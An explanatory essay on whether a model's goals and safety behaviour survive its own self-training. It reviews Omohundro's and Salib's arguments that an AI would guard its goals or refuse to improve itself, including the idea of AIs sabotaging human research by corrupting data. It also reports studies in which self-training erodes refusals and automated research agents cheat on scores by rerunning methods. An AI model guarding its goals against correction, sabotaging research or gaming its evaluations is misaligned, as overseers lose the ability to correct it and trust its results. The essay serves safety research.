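Whether training appears to have made a model safer can depend on the test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model that, after training on school maths, gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one safety benchmark and more on another. A low overall rate of misaligned answers can also hide a large shift in one kind of behaviour, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out.

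Rare and gradual changes are hard to detect with any test. A test of 1,000 answers will miss a fault that shows up once in 10,000 answers about 90 percent of the time. If each update lowers the model's score on some skill by half a point and the test has a margin of error of 3 points, no single update will look harmful, but after 20 updates the model will have lost 10 points. Comparing each new copy with the original model as well as the previous version would catch this gradual loss.

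Side effects also depend partly on chance. Ye and colleagues found that some datasets did not produce the same side effect when they repeated the training. A program should therefore keep the copy it tested rather than retrain on the same data later.

Training a trial copy also takes more compute than predicting the result, and it creates any harmful model before anyone can reject it. A shorter trial can reduce the compute needed. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of a full run from a description of the data and measurements from a brief test run. Its predictor outperformed simpler methods across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on one Qwen model. Looking inside the copy can also help detect side effects. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI identified an internal feature, which they call a toxic persona, that sometimes became more active in a fine-tuned model before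 the model's answers showed any misalignment.

Forecasts can also help decide what to test. No one can check a copy for every possible change, but a forecaster can read the data and suggest the most likely ones. It does not have to be very accurate to be useful, because a wrong suggestion only leads to an unnecessary test.

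## Do a model's goals survive its own training?

A change in a model's goals is harder to fix with further self-training than a lost skill. If a model gets worse at arithmetic, the next round of training can focus on arithmetic. But when a round makes the model more willing to deceive people, that more deceptive model writes the data for the next round and may also judge it.

Goal preservation requires a changed system to keep pursuing the original system's goals. According to the classical accounts, a self-improving AI would try to ensure this for its own reasons.

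### Why an AI would protect its goals

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) argued that improving its own program is one of the most useful things a chess-playing robot can do, because a better algorithm would help it win more games for the rest of its existence. But a modification that slightly altered its goals would be one of the most harmful, because everything it did afterwards would serve the wrong goal. If an agent that loves books came to value burning them, it would work against its old goal just as competently.

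Omohundro concluded that such a system would study itself in detail before changing anything. It would also write down its goals as a utility function, a formula that scores every outcome by how desirable it is. If its designers had left the goals implicit in an algorithm, later versions could easily damage them. Once the system had written the function, it would guard it against change.

He allowed for a few exceptions. For example, an agent in a conflict might gain by adding a taste for revenge to its utility function and letting its opponent see the change, because this would make its threat to retaliate believable. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro's paper behind the talk, predicts that sufficiently advanced AI of any design will protect its goals unless something counteracts that tendency, and he mentions neural nets by name in the talk.

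A neural network would have trouble following this programme, because it cannot look up its goals in its weights and copy them into a formula.

### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

Omohundro thought that trying to stop AI systems from improving themselves was hopeless. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, started from similar premises in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In the argument that follows, he uses words like "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how an AI would act.

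1. People have reason to fear highly capable AI. A capable system can have any goal, almost any goal gives it reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals they intend.
2. None of this depends on the builder being human. An AI that builds a more capable AI with different goals has created a stronger rival.
3. An AI that cannot align its successor, meaning make it share the AI's own goals, therefore has reason not to build one.
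4. An AI that changes itself faces the same risk, because the changed version may have different goals.

Suppose an AI makes paper clips because its developers rewarded it with a formula that counts them. If it built a second AI with the same formula, and the formula credited each AI only with its own clips, the two would compete for steel. The AI could avoid creating a competitor by instead retraining itself on new data with the same formula.

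Salib argues that this still does not preserve the AI's goals, because an AI does not necessarily learn to value what the formula measures. An AI that earned its rewards by bending metal into clips may have come to value bending. If it discovers during retraining that casting clips is more efficient, it may come to value casting instead. The original AI would not consider this an improvement, even though the retrained one scores higher on the formula.

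Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and it has happened in practice. Salib describes an AI that received rewards for opening chests in a virtual world, where each chest needed a key. The training worlds always had more chests than keys, so the AI learned to pick up every key. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

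To pass on its actual goals, the AI would have to find them among billions of weights, which nobody can currently do. Salib argues that this is a reason for an AI to decide against improving itself, even if it has a good way to change its weights. This differs from the opacity objection, which treats unreadable weights as an obstacle to self-improvement.

### Which ability comes first?

An AI will refrain from improving itself only if it recognises that doing so is risky and cannot yet remove the risk. Salib therefore considers three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning the improved version. These could appear in six orders.

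He thinks an AI will probably recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and learn to align its successors last. To recognise the risk, it must be aware of its own goals and of the possibility that a stronger system would have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a powerful AI than to build one with particular goals. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

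Salib predicts that progress will level off when AI reaches roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way," and resume once somebody solves alignment. If alignment were solved before then, an AI could improve itself without pausing, but people would probably find alignment easy too. He also suggests that AIs might cooperate to stop people from building more capable systems, for instance by corrupting research data.

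The short forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* uses the same idea to argue against forecasts of a sudden leap in capability. People who expect a misaligned AI to improve itself rapidly usually also believe that alignment is hard. The post argues that if alignment is hard, the AI will know this and will not risk creating a stronger version of itself with different goals unless it can solve alignment.

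Both arguments assume that the AI loses little by waiting. Suppose an AI expects its developers to replace it soon, so that it will achieve only 5 percent of what it wants. A stronger version has a 30 percent chance of sharing its goals, and would achieve 90 percent of them if it did. Improving itself raises the expected result from 5 to 27 percent, even though the stronger version probably won't share its goals. An AI also loses more by waiting if its goal is simple enough to verify in a successor than if its goals are complicated, so the argument may have the least effect on the AIs that most need restraint.

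### How much of this applies to self-training?

Salib's argument is about what an AI would choose, but in the self-training experiments people decided to run the training. He accepts that people could push AI to superhuman levels without its help. A model's reluctance would matter only if the model could refuse or spoil the training. Models sometimes reason about how training would change their values, and a model that writes its own training data has an unusual opportunity to influence the result. But models are poor at predicting what data will do to them, and a program that tests the copies would discard data that lowered their scores.

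It is also doubtful that these models have goals to protect. A small language model may act as a patient tutor or a villain, depending on its prompt. Salib excludes systems that lack even a basic model of their own goals. He regards them as tools rather than self-improving agents, though he thinks using such tools to improve AI is a serious danger. But the people who use a model still want some of its behavior to survive training, such as refusing to help build a bomb, whether or not refusing was ever its goal.

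Reversibility is a better answer to Salib for self-training than for most kinds of self-improvement. An AI that had replaced itself would have no reason, by its new standards, to change back, but a fine-tuning program can restore the old weights without the new version's agreement. Small steps also help, provided that something outside the model judges each new version. If each version judges the next, and every update changes the model's verdict on a different 1 percent of moral questions, each version will agree with its successor on 99 percent of them, but after 50 updates the model will disagree with the original on half.

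Some improvements should not change an AI's goals. An AI could use a calculator, run on faster chips or, like Armstrong's AI, change the process around it. Salib agrees that better hardware carries less risk, though an AI might need to build a chip factory to get it. This reply applies to much of what AI systems do in company research, such as making a training program faster without changing its output. It hardly applies to self-training, which changes the same weights that determine how the model treats people.

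### Safety after self-training

The experiments so far measure behaviour, mostly whether models refuse harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four models before and after Absolute Zero training, in which a model trains on coding puzzles it invents. The first three columns give the percentage of safe responses to different sets of harmful requests, and the last gives the percentage of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

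| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

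Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drops, because all 14 comparisons went the same way and SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000 requests. The smallest model gave only 18 fewer safe responses to HarmBench's 400 requests, but the smaller Coder model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests for malicious code to refusing one.

Shao and colleagues also repeated the training for 200 steps, tested the models every 10 steps, and found that safety declined gradually. They report that models became less safe even when the data they wrote contained nothing explicitly harmful. Absolute Zero's reward does nothing to preserve refusals. The team suspects that developers' safety training is often shallow and easily worn away. Ordinary fine-tuning can also wear it away, so the decline may not be due to the model writing its own data.

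A later round of safety training raised the smallest model's HarmBench score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, recovering 13 of the 18 safe responses it had lost. The team advises developers to test each update before using it, log every self-modification, and keep a safe version to return to.

SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer, picks new practice tasks based on its recent failures. After this training, it completed the unsafe action in 55.3 percent of risky test tasks, up from 39.5 percent. The rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 percent in one category, tasks involving CAPTCHAs.

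A model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay fixed. In one experiment, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-weight Qwen model collected strategies from earlier tasks and consulted them later. Its refusal rate for malicious code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent with no change to its weights. Telling the agent to treat these strategies as references rather than rules raised the rate to only 66.9 percent.

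The Absolute Zero models in the table had never been very safe. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) started with three small models that already followed instructions and refused 96 to 99 percent of harmful requests. They trained these models with Absolute Zero and with a method that improves mathematical reasoning. The refusal rate fell by 15 to 20 percentage points within 200 steps and settled at about 70 to 75 percent after 500.

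### Training on safe answers

Self-training can even remove refusals when the model starts out training on its own refusals. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, used a method in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher sees a question *x* and an extra cue *f*, while the student sees only the question. For an answer *y*, one version of the loss is

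L = Σₜ KL( p(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | x, y₍<t₎) )

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before position *t*, and KL measures how far apart the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next word are. Training makes the student answer without the cue as the teacher does with it. The updated student then becomes the teacher, and the process repeats.

The training questions were 20 harmful requests, all of which the models initially refused or answered safely. The cue was a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". With "Excellent", Qwen3-14B's rate of compliance with harmful requests on a separate test rose from 31 to 97 percent, and Phi-4's rose from 26 to 94 percent. Performance on maths and instruction-following stayed intact, so a test of general ability would not have revealed the change. The cue "Do not help with my request" did not make the models more compliant.

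A model that trains on its own answers under unchanged conditions should not change on average, but the cue makes the teacher differ from the student. Adding the cue to a prompt left the original model's compliance unchanged or lowered it, so the cue's immediate effect does not explain the danger, which appeared only with repetition.

The reported figures come from the points in training where the models were most misaligned, so stopping earlier could have limited the damage. When the student wrote the answers and the teacher only supplied probabilities, "Excellent" raised compliance to between 47 and 57 percent. Random harmless questions did not cause the problem, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues found some that did, using gradients to estimate which questions would push the model towards unsafe answers. They suggest using the same calculation to filter training data. In Qwen3 models from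 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the problem got worse with size.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports more reassuring results. In 54 self-improvement runs on six models, a shared core of values persisted and no model developed values favouring deception or harm. Whether a model stopped modifying itself depended more on the model than on what it was asked to optimise. The models included commercial ones such as Claude and Grok, whose weights outsiders cannot normally retrain at will, so the runs may be weak evidence about the effects of changing weights.

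### Can AI systems repair the damage?

Training aimed at safety can also make a model safer. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion weights. The failures included deception, flattery and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

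The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions. Each score was the fraction of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. The program combined the scores with a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. Closing 80 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third gives a total of zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving only on the easiest benchmarks.

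The top method for each of the ten failures also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods the team chose for further tests kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They usually also worked in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. The researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

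Three-quarters of the 1,601 methods used answers the target model had written, and the rules forbade copying from a stronger model. So self-made data can repair a model's behaviour as well as damage it, when people have external tests for the behaviour they want.

The agents' methods had side effects that the tests could miss. A method failed the check on general ability only if a score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points, enough to fall clearly outside the margin of error. All ten winning methods made instruction-following worse, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The agents also cheated in 39 of their attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts produced a winning method.

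In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours and with only about 2,400 examples, it brought the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Salib's prediction assumes that aligning a stronger system is harder than building one, but this result is some evidence that aligning a stronger system may be practical for known faults. However, Sonnet optimised against the same kind of audit that produced the score. Chen and colleagues caution that their results cover only failures that someone can already measure, and they did not test whether the repairs would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

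### Passing tests and knowing that goals survived

Passing a test is good evidence only about how a model handles questions like those in the test. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes tracking several measures of drift during self-improvement and penalising broken constraints, which broadens the test but doesn't remove this limit.

Salib's treasure-hunting AI shows why more questions of the same kind may not help. While chests outnumbered keys, an AI that valued keys would have behaved the same as one that valued opening chests. The testers could tell them apart only in a world with spare keys, and they had to think of building one. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

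To know that a model's goals survived training, someone would need a reason to expect the same goals in situations nobody has tested. An exact copy of the weights provides one, because it computes the same outputs from the same inputs. So does a proof that a new search routine always returns the same results as the old one. Self-training provides neither, because it is meant to change what the model does. Someone would have to separate the intended changes from any change in goals.

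The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes formal results showing that idealised agents would preserve their goals under certain conditions. It also covers formal work on how an agent could justify trusting a successor too complex for it to simulate. It is still unknown whether anything similar can hold for language models over many updates.

Test results and a saved copy of the old weights may be enough for a developer releasing one model, but not for the guarantee Yudkowsky wanted, which had to hold through a billion modifications. To show with 95 percent confidence that each update has less than a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the model's goals, testers would need a reliable way to detect corruption and about three million updates in which none occurred.

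Liu and colleagues tried to get something stronger than a test from partial knowledge of a model's inner workings. They identified the internal features that contribute most to refusals, fewer than 2 percent of the total, and penalised training for changing how active these features are. Their theorem states that if the penalty term stays below ε, then

|change in refusal rate| ≤ C√ε

where *C* is a constant that depends on the model and the number of features. They report that this preserved refusals better than adding a reward for safe answers, with little loss of ability.

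The guarantee covers refusals of a given set of harmful requests, which is much narrower than a model's goals. It also depends on having found the right features, which the team checked by experiment but did not prove. If training teaches the model to comply through some other mechanism, the refusals could disappear while the protected features stay almost unchanged.
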